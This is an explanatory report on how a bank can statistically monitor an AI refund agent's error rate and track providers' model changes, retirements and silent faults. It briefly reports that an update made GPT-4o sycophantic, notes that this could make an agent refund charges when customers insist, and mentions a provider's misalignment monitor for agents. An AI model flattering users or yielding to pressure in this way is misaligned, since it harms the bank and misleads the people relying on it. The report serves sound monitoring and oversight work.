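
If the bank sees no errors in n cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce n cases in a row without an error less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that refunds go wrong less than 0.5% of the time, the bank needs about 600 refunds without an error, which takes 18 days. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, which takes three months. If the bank let the agent pay new recipients, a severe action, and the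 agent did so 20 times a month, 600 payments without an error would take two and a half years.

Finding even one error increases the number of cases needed. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n with one error and about 6.3/n with two, so a bank that finds one wrong refund needs about 950 cases to show a rate below 0.5%.

The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't estimate the likely rate. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no trial patient had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make them seem more common than they are. The bound also depends on how many events are detected, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the bank's reviewers catch only 90% of wrong refunds, the bound for 600 apparently clean refunds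 rises from 0.5% to 0.56%.

A good agent can easily fail to show that it is reliable. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 refunds. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, allows a third verdict besides pass and fail. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but after 50 trials the lower confidence bound is 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". A bank could use the same label for an agent that has issued 200 clean refunds, since its true error rate could still be 1.5%.

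These records also cover only one version of the agent. After a provider update, the count of clean refunds restarts at zero, and for the next 18 days the bank can't show from live refunds alone that the new version meets the threshold.

### What a month's count shows

At the tolerated rate of 0.5%, the bank expects five wrong refunds in 1,000 and would see ten or more by chance in about 3% of months. At a true rate of 2%, it would see ten or more in over 99% of months. Ten errors in a month are therefore good evidence that the agent is over the threshold.

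Reaching the stop level, at the sixth error, is much weaker evidence of a real breach. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% would reach it in 38% of months, and six errors in 1,000 refunds are compatible with any true rate between about 0.2% and 1.3%. Six errors still show that something has changed, because the original agent would make that many or more in a month only about once in 140 years.

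The bank can still stop the agent at the sixth error. The stop level limits losses, and six wrong refunds have cost about 12,000 dollars whether they came from a bad agent or from chance. Waiting for a tenth error would cost another 8,000 dollars, and the bank may not need to know the cause before it stops the agent.

A monthly count often misses smaller changes. If the true rate rose to 1%, twice what the bank tolerates, the count would reach ten in only 54% of months. Counting monthly is also slow, since a bank that checks only at the end of the month would pay for all 20 wrong refunds made after the update.

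### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Checking every day with an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. The original agent makes a wrong refund on about 3.3% of days, so a single wrong refund is unusual enough to fail a daily test at the conventional 5% level. Each test has its intended error rate, but if the bank runs 30 of them a month, the agent will fail at least one in 63% of months.

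Li measured this problem on AI graders, using streams of results in which nothing had changed. Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level on a rolling window after each new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When Li introduced a change, some of the test's apparent detections came before the change.

### A running total

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one case to the next. It was developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, and hospitals now use it to monitor deaths after surgery. Machine-learning texts usually call it the Page-Hinkley test, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows that the two are mathematically equivalent.

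The bank first chooses a normal error rate, here 0.1%, and a bad one that it wants to detect, here 0.5%. Each refund then changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier its outcome is at the bad rate than at the normal one, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, set out for surgery:

- A wrong refund adds ln(0.005 / 0.001) = 1.61.
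- A clean refund adds ln(0.995 / 0.999) = −0.004.
- If the total would fall below zero, the bank sets it to zero.
- If the total reaches 5, the bank raises an alarm.

After the update, the agent makes a wrong refund about once in 50. With errors evenly spaced, the total would develop as follows.

| Event | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong refund | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 50 clean refunds | −0.20 | 1.41 |
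| Second wrong refund | +1.61 | 3.02 |
| 50 clean refunds | −0.20 | 2.82 |
| Third wrong refund | +1.61 | 4.43 |
| 50 clean refunds | −0.20 | 4.23 |
| Fourth wrong refund | +1.61 | 5.84, alarm |

Real errors are less regular, but the fourth one triggers the alarm about 97% of the time. On average, the alarm comes after about 200 refunds, or six days. Three errors can never trigger it from a total of zero, because they add only 4.83. The original agent would trigger a false alarm about once in nine years. The warning at the third error of a calendar month comes about a day earlier but gives a false alarm every year. It also starts again on the first of each month, so it would miss two errors on 30 April followed by two on 1 May, which the CUSUM would catch.

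Because the CUSUM's total can't fall below zero, a good record can't hide a sudden decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the CUSUM with a surgical chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths and has no such floor. They simulated a surgeon whose patients had a 10% risk of death, then added six deaths in a row. Shortly afterwards, every CUSUM was above its limit, but only 32% of the other charts were. In the rest, earlier survivals had offset too much of the effect of the six deaths.

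The alarm level determines the balance between speed and false alarms.

| Alarm level | False alarms at a true rate of 0.1% | Average refunds to an alarm at 0.5% | Average refunds to an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One a year | 640 | 120 |
| 4 | One in three years | 890 | 155 |
| 5 | One in nine years | 1,140 | 200 |

A bank could use level 3 for an inquiry that costs 500 dollars and level 5 for something more expensive. Even the most sensitive setting takes almost three weeks to detect a rise to 0.5%, because the agent makes so few errors. Choosing a different bad rate helps only a little. Steiner and Woodall designed their chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death. When they raised the simulated death rate from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients, 12% of the charts were above their limit at the 200th patient. A chart designed for that rise would have signalled in 15% of cases.

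A CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. Cordier and colleagues treat the period since the total was last at zero as the bad spell, and compare the errors in it with the number expected. In the table above, the spell begins at the first wrong refund and contains four errors, when about 0.15 would be expected from the original agent. The bank can then look for a provider notice or a change to its own instructions shortly before that date. After an alarm, the bank resets the total to zero and continues monitoring.

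### Tests that stay valid however often the bank looks

A CUSUM left running long enough will give a false alarm, even if the agent never changes. It controls the average time between false alarms. An "anytime-valid" test gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever giving a false alarm, no matter when or how often anyone looks. It is a kind of sequential test, which examines evidence as it arrives instead of fixing the sample size in advance.

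*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea as a series of bets. Someone starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, so the bettor can't gain on average. By Ville's inequality, the bettor's wealth then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so an alarm set at that level has at most a 5% chance of ever going off when nothing is wrong.

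For refunds, the bank can bet with the same numbers as in the CUSUM. A wrong refund multiplies the wealth by 5, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.996. If the bank starts the test on the day of a provider update, two wrong refunds raise the wealth to 25 dollars, before the reductions from clean refunds. That is enough to set off the alarm if both occur within the first 57 refunds. Otherwise, the alarm usually requires a third wrong refund. An agent with a 2% error rate would set it off after about four days on average.

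The same test does badly if the change comes late. After three months without an error, the wealth would have shrunk to six millionths of a dollar, and it would take at least ten wrong refunds to reach $20. The credit problem returns because the test has no floor, and removing the floor is what makes the stronger guarantee possible. The bank could sensibly start an anytime-valid test whenever it knows of a new version, and keep a CUSUM running to catch unannounced changes.

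The alarm at 20 dollars shows only that the rate is above 0.1%. To show that it is above the tolerated 0.5%, the bank can bet on a rate of 2% against 0.5%. Each wrong refund then multiplies the wealth by 4, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.985. If the true rate is 2%, showing that it exceeds 0.5% takes roughly nine days.

### Recent uses on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models. On the streams where the repeated standard test failed, Li's anytime-valid test gave false alarms about 3% of the time. It detected a mild change of grader in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A Page-Hinkley test, a form of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low with a carefully calibrated threshold, but it detected that change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. A CUSUM's power depends on the weights and threshold chosen, so other versions may detect more,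 but the result suggests that a bank should try its chart on simulated changes before relying on it.

Richter and colleagues compared a model's current answers with those of an earlier version, using only the access an ordinary customer has. They needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change, and their false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Their test also has a tolerance setting, so a bank could ignore differences too small to matter.

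Human verdicts are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model judges most cases and a small human-checked sample is used to correct its average error. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, but detection is then slower. The method could suit the bank's messages, since people review only 500 of the 9,000.

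However, Zhang and colleagues monitor the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. If the bank's agent had issued 3,000 refunds with an error rate of 0.1% and the rate then rose to 2%, the overall average would take another 800 refunds to pass 0.5%, even with perfect measurement, and 16 of those refunds would be wrong.

In *E-valuator* (2025), Sadhuka and colleagues apply the betting idea within a single run of an agent. A checking model scores the run after each step, and the test raises an alarm once the scores look sufficiently more like those of past failures than those of past successes. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the method can also set its threshold from past runs, which detects more failures but weakens the guarantee. A bank might use such a test to pause a conversation before a refund, but it would provide little evidence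 of whether the agent's overall error rate had changed.

An alarm doesn't reveal the cause, as work on conventional bank models shows. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers repay early, so a model of early repayment can predict too few even if it ranks borrowers as well as before. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates errors in the overall level from errors in ranking by taking the month's number of early repayments as given and testing only which loans were repaid. On American mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, the test of the overall level first raised an alarm in January 2018, while an anytime-valid test for a serious weakening of the model's scores raised none during the whole period.

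Another of Xu's tests, which starts over every month, found a decline in one model in April 2018. The test checks for any change, and it guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average. The bank could face a similar ambiguity if a new fee brought in more difficult complaints, because wrong refunds would rise even though the model had not changed.

### Watching many actions at once

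If the bank ran a CUSUM with an alarm level of 5 on each of ten actions, and each chart gave a false alarm once in nine years, the bank would get a false alarm about every ten or eleven months. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) examined a larger system, which monitored 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 English hospital trusts. Each chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, but together the charts could produce up to 17 false alarms a year. Over three years, chance might account for 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%.

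The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With ten anytime-valid tests and an overall limit of 5%, each would need to reach 200 dollars instead of 20. In the refund test, that takes one or two more errors. Li used this correction to monitor 30 combinations of topic and rating criterion, which raised the alarm level from 10 to 300. The correction works even when the tests are related, as they will be for actions that depend on the same model.

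The bank can divide the limit unequally. It could give refunds four of the five percentage points, with an alarm at 25 dollars, and let the other nine actions share the last point, with alarms at 900 dollars. Lookups produce so much data that the higher threshold would hardly delay their alarms.

Chance also affects what happens after an alarm. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but noted that some of the fall could be a return to normal after a run of bad luck. Similarly, if the bank rewrites its agent's instructions after a bad month and the next month has five or fewer wrong refunds, that is weak evidence that the new instructions helped, because an agent whose error rate stayed at 0.5% would do that well 62% of the time.

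### Errors that arrive in bursts

All these calculations assume independent errors, but one misread fee rule can cause many wrong refunds in a day. If errors always came in groups of four, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would have a 47% chance of issuing 600 refunds without an error, compared with 5% under the rule of three. The bank would then need about 2,400 refunds without an error for the same confidence.

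False alarms become more common too. An agent that made four wrong refunds on one day every four months would still average one a month, but it would set off the CUSUM each time. The bank should probably still want that alarm, because it has lost 8,000 dollars and a single cause may be easy to fix, but it shouldn't conclude that the agent's long-run error rate has risen.

One remedy is to count errors by cause. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robot-controlling agents, runs each of 40 tasks in three variants. When it compares models, it groups the three results from each task, because an agent that fails one variant is likely to fail the others. The bank could likewise count errors with the same cause only once in its statistical tests, while still counting every wrong refund against its loss allowance.

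### Verdicts that arrive late

A refund can be wrong even if nobody has complained about it yet. Hospitals handle this kind of delay with a fixed waiting period. In *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), an operation counts as a failure if the patient has a bad outcome within a set number of days, so the chart can't count it as a success until that time has passed.

If the bank waited 14 days for complaints before it scored each refund, the CUSUM would catch the update after about 20 days instead of six. The agent would make about nine more wrong refunds in the meantime, costing nearly 19,000 dollars. Scoring errors immediately and clean refunds two weeks later would be faster, but the total could be up to 1.9 too high, which would cause more false alarms. Treating every recent refund as clean would make the total too low, and a new version would look safest just after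 its release.

Reviewing every refund within a day or so avoids most of the problem, and here it costs less than the delay. The reports also have to arrive quickly. In the English hospital system, 13 to 22 weeks passed between a death rate crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*.

### What counting can't certify

To show that a catastrophic error happens less than once in a million refunds, the bank would need about three million refunds without one. At 1,000 refunds a month, this would take 250 years, and the provider would replace the model long before then. A better statistical test would not solve this, because a few thousand refunds would probably include no catastrophic error whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

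Larger deployers have the same difficulty at a different scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in live use would produce about a hundred failures.

Aviation has long faced this problem. Rules for commercial aircraft require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that software checks can't demonstrate this directly. Engineers instead use the checks to gain confidence that faults are rare, and infer from this that failures will be rare too. This reasoning requires software that people can inspect, so it is hard to apply to a language model. It does apply to the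 few lines of code that enforce a hard limit.

The bank's 2,500-dollar limit on a single refund holds no matter how badly the agent misreads a complaint. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues for such limits after testing an inexpensive model on airline customer service. The model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts but completed only 8% of tasks in all five attempts, and the runs that broke policy produced no error message. A fixed check in the code blocks a known forbidden step on every run, but it covers only the steps someone thought to forbid, and it prevents the result only if the agent has no other way to reach it.

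Early signs can provide evidence of a problem before a disaster happens. Suppose the bank's software blocks 12 oversized refund requests in a normal month. If the number doubled to 24, the bank could be fairly sure within a month that something had changed, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 700 months. A rise in wrong refunds from one to two would be almost no evidence of a change. The increase in blocked requests shows that the agent is attempting more forbidden refunds, but not how often it will find a harmful action that nobody has blocked.

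In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast harmful answers. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even when it produced none in the test. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

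Such a forecast assumes that live use contains the same kinds of input as the test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In other settings, they reduced the error by retraining the model to fail more predictably, but a bank that rents its model usually can't do that.

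Stress tests make rare failures easier to find by staging many dangerous situations. If the agent handles 3,000 staged fraud attempts without a severe error, its failure rate in such attempts is below 0.1% by the rule of three. If at most one live conversation in 1,000 is such an attempt, severe errors from fraud attempts should occur in fewer than one conversation in a million.

That figure depends on the staged attempts resembling the real ones, and fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Good testers also adapt, choosing each attack based on the results of the last, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), tests built on the betting idea can keep their false alarm guarantee however testers use past results to choose the next attack. A single severe error in a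 stress test shows that the failure is possible, and the bank can add a hard limit against it without knowing how often it would occur.

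## How providers change models, and what they disclose

A bank restarts its count of clean refunds whenever the provider changes the agent's model, so it needs to know when that happens. Pinning a model version doesn't fully prevent changes, because the provider can still change the serving software and will eventually retire the version. In 2026, Google also began routing requests for certain stable models to newer ones.

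### What a provider can change

| What changes | Does a pinned version protect the bank? | Is notice usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, while the version is in service and the provider keeps its promise | Yes, as a new version |
| The provider's own system prompt | Not by itself | No |
| Safety filters | No | Sometimes |
| Routing between models | Not if the provider redirects the name | Usually for planned changes, not for faults |
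| Numerical precision | Not reliably | No |
| Serving software | No | Seldom |
| Default settings | Not always, but setting the value explicitly helps | Usually, in a change log |
| Retirement of the version | No | Yes, from about two weeks to six months |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A bank that calls a model directly writes its own, but consumer chat products and agents that the provider runs can also contain instructions from the provider.

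Safety filters can affect an agent even when its model stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring that checks the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If the monitoring stopped a conversation after the bank's agent had promised a refund but before it issued one, the customer would be left waiting. Stricter filters could therefore increase missed actions.

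Numerical precision is the number of digits the provider's servers keep in their calculations. Keeping fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run, and the rounding rarely matters. But if the model rates "issue the refund" and "ask another question" as almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it chooses. Changes to serving software can have the same effect if they alter the order of the calculations. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights, but most customers are told less than this about such work.

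Defaults are easier to control. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5 did a medium amount of reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.1 did none, and GPT-5.5 did a medium amount again. A bank that moved to or from GPT-5.1 without setting the reasoning level itself would have changed that level as well as the model. Defaults can also change for customers who stay on the same model. In May 2026 OpenAI began keeping cached prompts for up to 24 hours by default for most organisations, which shouldn't alter an agent's choices but might matter to a bank's privacy office.

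An explicit setting works only while the provider accepts it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its API. A request that includes it now gets an error.

### The written policies in late 2026

The providers differ most in how much notice they give and in what happens to a request that names a retired version.

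| Company | Stated notice before retirement | What happens to the old name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google, developer service | At least two weeks for previews | Some names lead to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Sets a date once the next stable version is out | Requests typically fail |
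| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days for general models | Requests fail, but Microsoft may upgrade some deployments first |
| Amazon Bedrock | Set for each model; usually six months, sometimes 45 days | Requests fail |

OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It emails affected customers and publishes the dates, and programs can read a model's shutdown date from a field in its model list. The notice has sometimes been shorter than the general rule. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January, and gave no reason for the shorter period. A customer on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

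Anthropic keeps closely to its minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring a model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model stopped working on 30 November. Anthropic retired the dated name and the undated alias together, so using the alias would not have kept an agent running. It emails customers of its own service about retirements, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

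Cloud resellers can set their own schedules for the same model. On Azure, Microsoft promises to keep a general model for at least 365 days after launch. However, an agent can change before its model's retirement date. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to start on 9 March 2026, before the model's retirement on 31 March.

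Amazon changed its policy for retiring models on its Bedrock service during the year. For models launched from 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's card for the notice period, which is either six months or 45 days according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a training blog. Older models keep the earlier terms, under which AWS promised to offer each model for at least 12 months and give at least six months' notice before withdrawing it. Under those terms, AWS does not move customers to a new model automatically.

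A bank can check whether these periods are long enough to gather the evidence it needs. Suppose it moves all its refunds to the replacement model on the day of the notice and finds no errors before the provider retires the old version. By the rule of three, it could then show the following.

| Notice | Refunds in that time | Error rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 467 | Above 0.64% |
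| 45 days | 1,500 | Above 0.2% |
| 60 days | 2,000 | Above 0.15% |
| Three months | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| Six months | 6,000 | Above 0.05% |

Two weeks is too short to show that the new version meets the bank's 0.5% threshold, even if it makes no errors. Sixty days is long enough, with time left to go back to the old version if the new one does badly. Both estimates assume no errors, but a replacement as good as the original agent would have only a 14% chance of making none in 2,000 refunds.

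### When an old name leads to a new model

Google's developer service had the most awkward changes of 2026 for anyone who relies on pinned model names. In its naming guide, Google recommended a specific stable model for most live applications and gave gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On 8 October it deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It also deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, released only eight weeks earlier, and routed those requests to gemini-3.8-flash. Google's change log gives the same date for the announcement and the rerouting.

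On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, the company deprecated two of them on 2 November. From 1 December, Google sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from a different product line. It warned that the replacement handled tool calls differently enough to break existing software. Google also gave two weeks' notice that from 15 December it will send requests for gemini-4-argon, released in October, to gemini-4-carbon.

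Redirecting an old model name to a new model keeps an application running, which may be what the owner of a shopping assistant wants. For an agent that issues refunds, an error is probably safer, because the bank would notice at once and staff could handle the 33 or so refunds a day. With redirection, the agent would keep issuing refunds using a model the bank might never have tested.

Two Google services can also treat the same model name differently. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.5-flash and gemini-3.7-flash as supported on 16 November, more than a month after the developer service began redirecting them. A bank should therefore record both the service its agent calls and the model name it uses.

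### Changes that went wrong

Three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. According to Anthropic, one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected under 1% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third disrupted the step that selects the most likely next words. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its evaluations had not caught the problems users were reporting.

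A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose a month-long fault raised the rate of wrong refunds from 0.1% to 2% in only 16% of the bank's refund conversations. The overall rate would be about 0.4%, still below the tolerated 0.5%, but the monthly loss would rise from 2,000 dollars to about 8,000. The bank would probably reach its warning level but not its stop level. It would then be wrong to rule out the fault as the cause just because most conversations looked normal.

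In OpenAI's best-known case, an update to the model itself made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It later explained that its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is another example of the problem with averages, because the measures OpenAI relied on did not include sycophancy. The same tendency might make a bank's agent more willing to refund charges when customers insist.

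A change to a chatbot's instructions can greatly alter its behaviour, and a customer who checks only the model version would not detect it. This kind of change was blamed for two incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and review changes to them more strictly. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages after another update to its instructions, which was live for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

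Smaller faults continued in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and three days later fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the bank had tested its agent on photographed receipts during those three days, its results would have been out of date after the fix. In March, OpenAI had fixed a similar but smaller bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The bank might still have wanted to repeat its tests, because even an improvement can change which refunds the agent grants.

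Users can also easily suspect a change where there was none. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Chance could easily explain the difference, because a model that fails a prompt one time in five will still pass it five times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

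### An early study and its critics

Much of the concern about models changing over time began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several kinds of task. In the most quoted result, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

Critics soon noted that much of this fall came from formatting. The June version tended to wrap its code in marks that help a chat window display it. Chen and colleagues ran each reply exactly as it came, so the marks alone made a program fail. The result therefore showed that an update could break software that relied on the old format, but not that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. For a deployer, such a break can matter just as much as a decline in skill. A bank would have the same problem if its code read an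 account number from the agent's text and a new version began to put the number in bold.

The study is also weak evidence that providers change models without disclosing it. Chishti and colleagues say the fall happened "without any version change", but Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI had announced and that developers could request by name. A customer who had pinned the March version would have kept it until OpenAI retired it. The study better supports testing each new version before adopting it.

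### Why providers don't always give notice

Capacity is the reason providers give most openly for retiring models. Every old version takes up servers that could run a newer one. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason in September when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. OpenAI wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose between models, according to an email to customers reproduced in *Deprecation notice* (2026).

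These reasons explain why providers retire versions, but they don't justify short notice. Security is a better argument for short notice. If a provider finds that a certain phrase gets past its safety filter, announcing the repair two weeks early would tell attackers about the weakness while they could still use it. Advance notice can also delay bug fixes. Two weeks' notice of OpenAI's image repair would have left the model poor at understanding images for two more weeks.

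Providers adjust their serving software often, and few of the changes affect any given customer. If the bank received a notice for every change, its staff would probably stop reading the notices.

Providers can still give notice after a change. OpenAI announced the image repair the same day, which helped customers who needed to retest. A dated entry such as "safety filter updated" would give attackers little help, but would let a bank check whether a sudden rise in refused refunds coincided with the change.

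### What a contract can add

A published policy can change, as Amazon's did in September, and standard contracts often give the provider broad freedom to change its models. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks terms of service, Amazon's terms allow it to change or discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice", but the clause doesn't specify how long the notice must be. Google Cloud's terms set notice periods for certain Gemini products, such as its programming assistant, but only for the features they list. A bank should check whether its own model is on such a list.

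Some buyers have obtained more time with older models. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS allows customers to make private arrangements with a model's maker, and it offers extended access to some older models at a price the maker sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Barking Iguana reports a price of $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If each refund conversation used 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, handling 1,000 refunds a month would cost about $90. That is much less than the cost of a single wrong refund, so paying for a few more months of testing could be well worthwhile.

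These arrangements extend access to a version. They don't promise to freeze the serving software, which caused the faults at Anthropic. A bank with enough bargaining power could ask for four things:

- Notice of at least 60 days before the provider retires a version, moves an alias or redirects a name, sent to a shared address at the bank and not just to one developer.
- An error, instead of a different model, in response to any request for a retired version.
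- A freeze on the version and its configuration for an agreed period, with exceptions for security repairs that the provider reports afterwards.
- A report on each incident that affects quality, with the models concerned, the start and end times and the share of requests affected.

The freeze is probably the hardest to obtain because most customers share the same servers, though it is more realistic on dedicated capacity. A bank could also run an openly available model on its own machines and freeze everything, but it would have to maintain the system and use a model some months behind the best.

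Incident reports may be the most valuable of the four for the effort involved. If the bank knew that a fault had lasted from Tuesday morning to Thursday evening, it could review the 100 or so refunds from those three days. Without those times, it might have to review a whole month of refunds. Smaller banks will often have to accept the standard terms and rely on their own records and tests.

### A list of triggers

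The bank can treat seven kinds of event as triggers.

| Trigger | How the bank finds out | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new version | Change log or email | Email sent to someone who has left the bank |
| An alias moves, or an old name leads to a new model | Change log, email or the model name in the response | A change announced only on the day |
| A retirement date is approaching | The provider's list of dates | A different date at a cloud reseller |
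| The identifier in the response changes | The bank's own logs | Any change made under the same identifier |
| The provider reports an incident | Status page or later report | Faults the provider hasn't noticed or disclosed |
| A detector raises an alarm | The bank's regular tests of the model | Changes too small or too rare for the tests |
| The bank changes its own instructions, tools or settings | Its release records | Edits that staff consider too minor to record |

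Software can watch for several of these by comparing the model identifier in each response with the last one and reading the shutdown dates that OpenAI publishes. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which can reveal a forgotten application that still depends on a version about to be retired. Reading change logs is harder to automate, because a change may affect the bank even if the log entry doesn't name the bank's model. The entry for OpenAI's change to cached prompts, for example, named only the services involved. Someone at the bank should be responsible for reading the logs, with a deputy for holidays.

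The bank's own changes also belong on the list, partly because they make the effects of a provider's changes harder to identify. If the bank rewrites its refund instructions in the same week that an alias switches to a new model version, and wrong refunds then rise, the bank can't tell from the error count which change was responsible. When the provider has given a date for the switch, the bank can hold back its own changes until it has tested the new version.

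## Detecting that the provider's model has changed

The bank can look for unannounced changes to the model by sending it the same test prompts every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. But answers to identical prompts vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the bank has to decide how much variation to treat as a sign of a change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x when the bank took its baseline, and Q(y | x) the same probability today. The bank starts from the assumption that

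P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x,

and raises an alarm if the two samples differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the tester can run a copy to get the baseline. Nobody outside the provider has a copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, customers can only compare such a service with samples they collected from it earlier. The bank therefore needs to collect its baseline before anything changes, ideally on the day it approves a version.

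### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. It then picks a token at random with those probabilities. At a high temperature, many tokens have a chance. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score wins almost every time.

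The scores also fluctuate. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept varying around their averages. Providers process different customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly affects rounding. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

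The bank therefore can't just check that today's answer matches yesterday's. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set two open-weight models to always choose the top-scoring token, then compared their own copies with several commercial services on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly.

### Comparing whole replies

Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses only the text of the replies.

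1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of ten replies to each, once for the baseline and again for the check.
2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the old and new replies.
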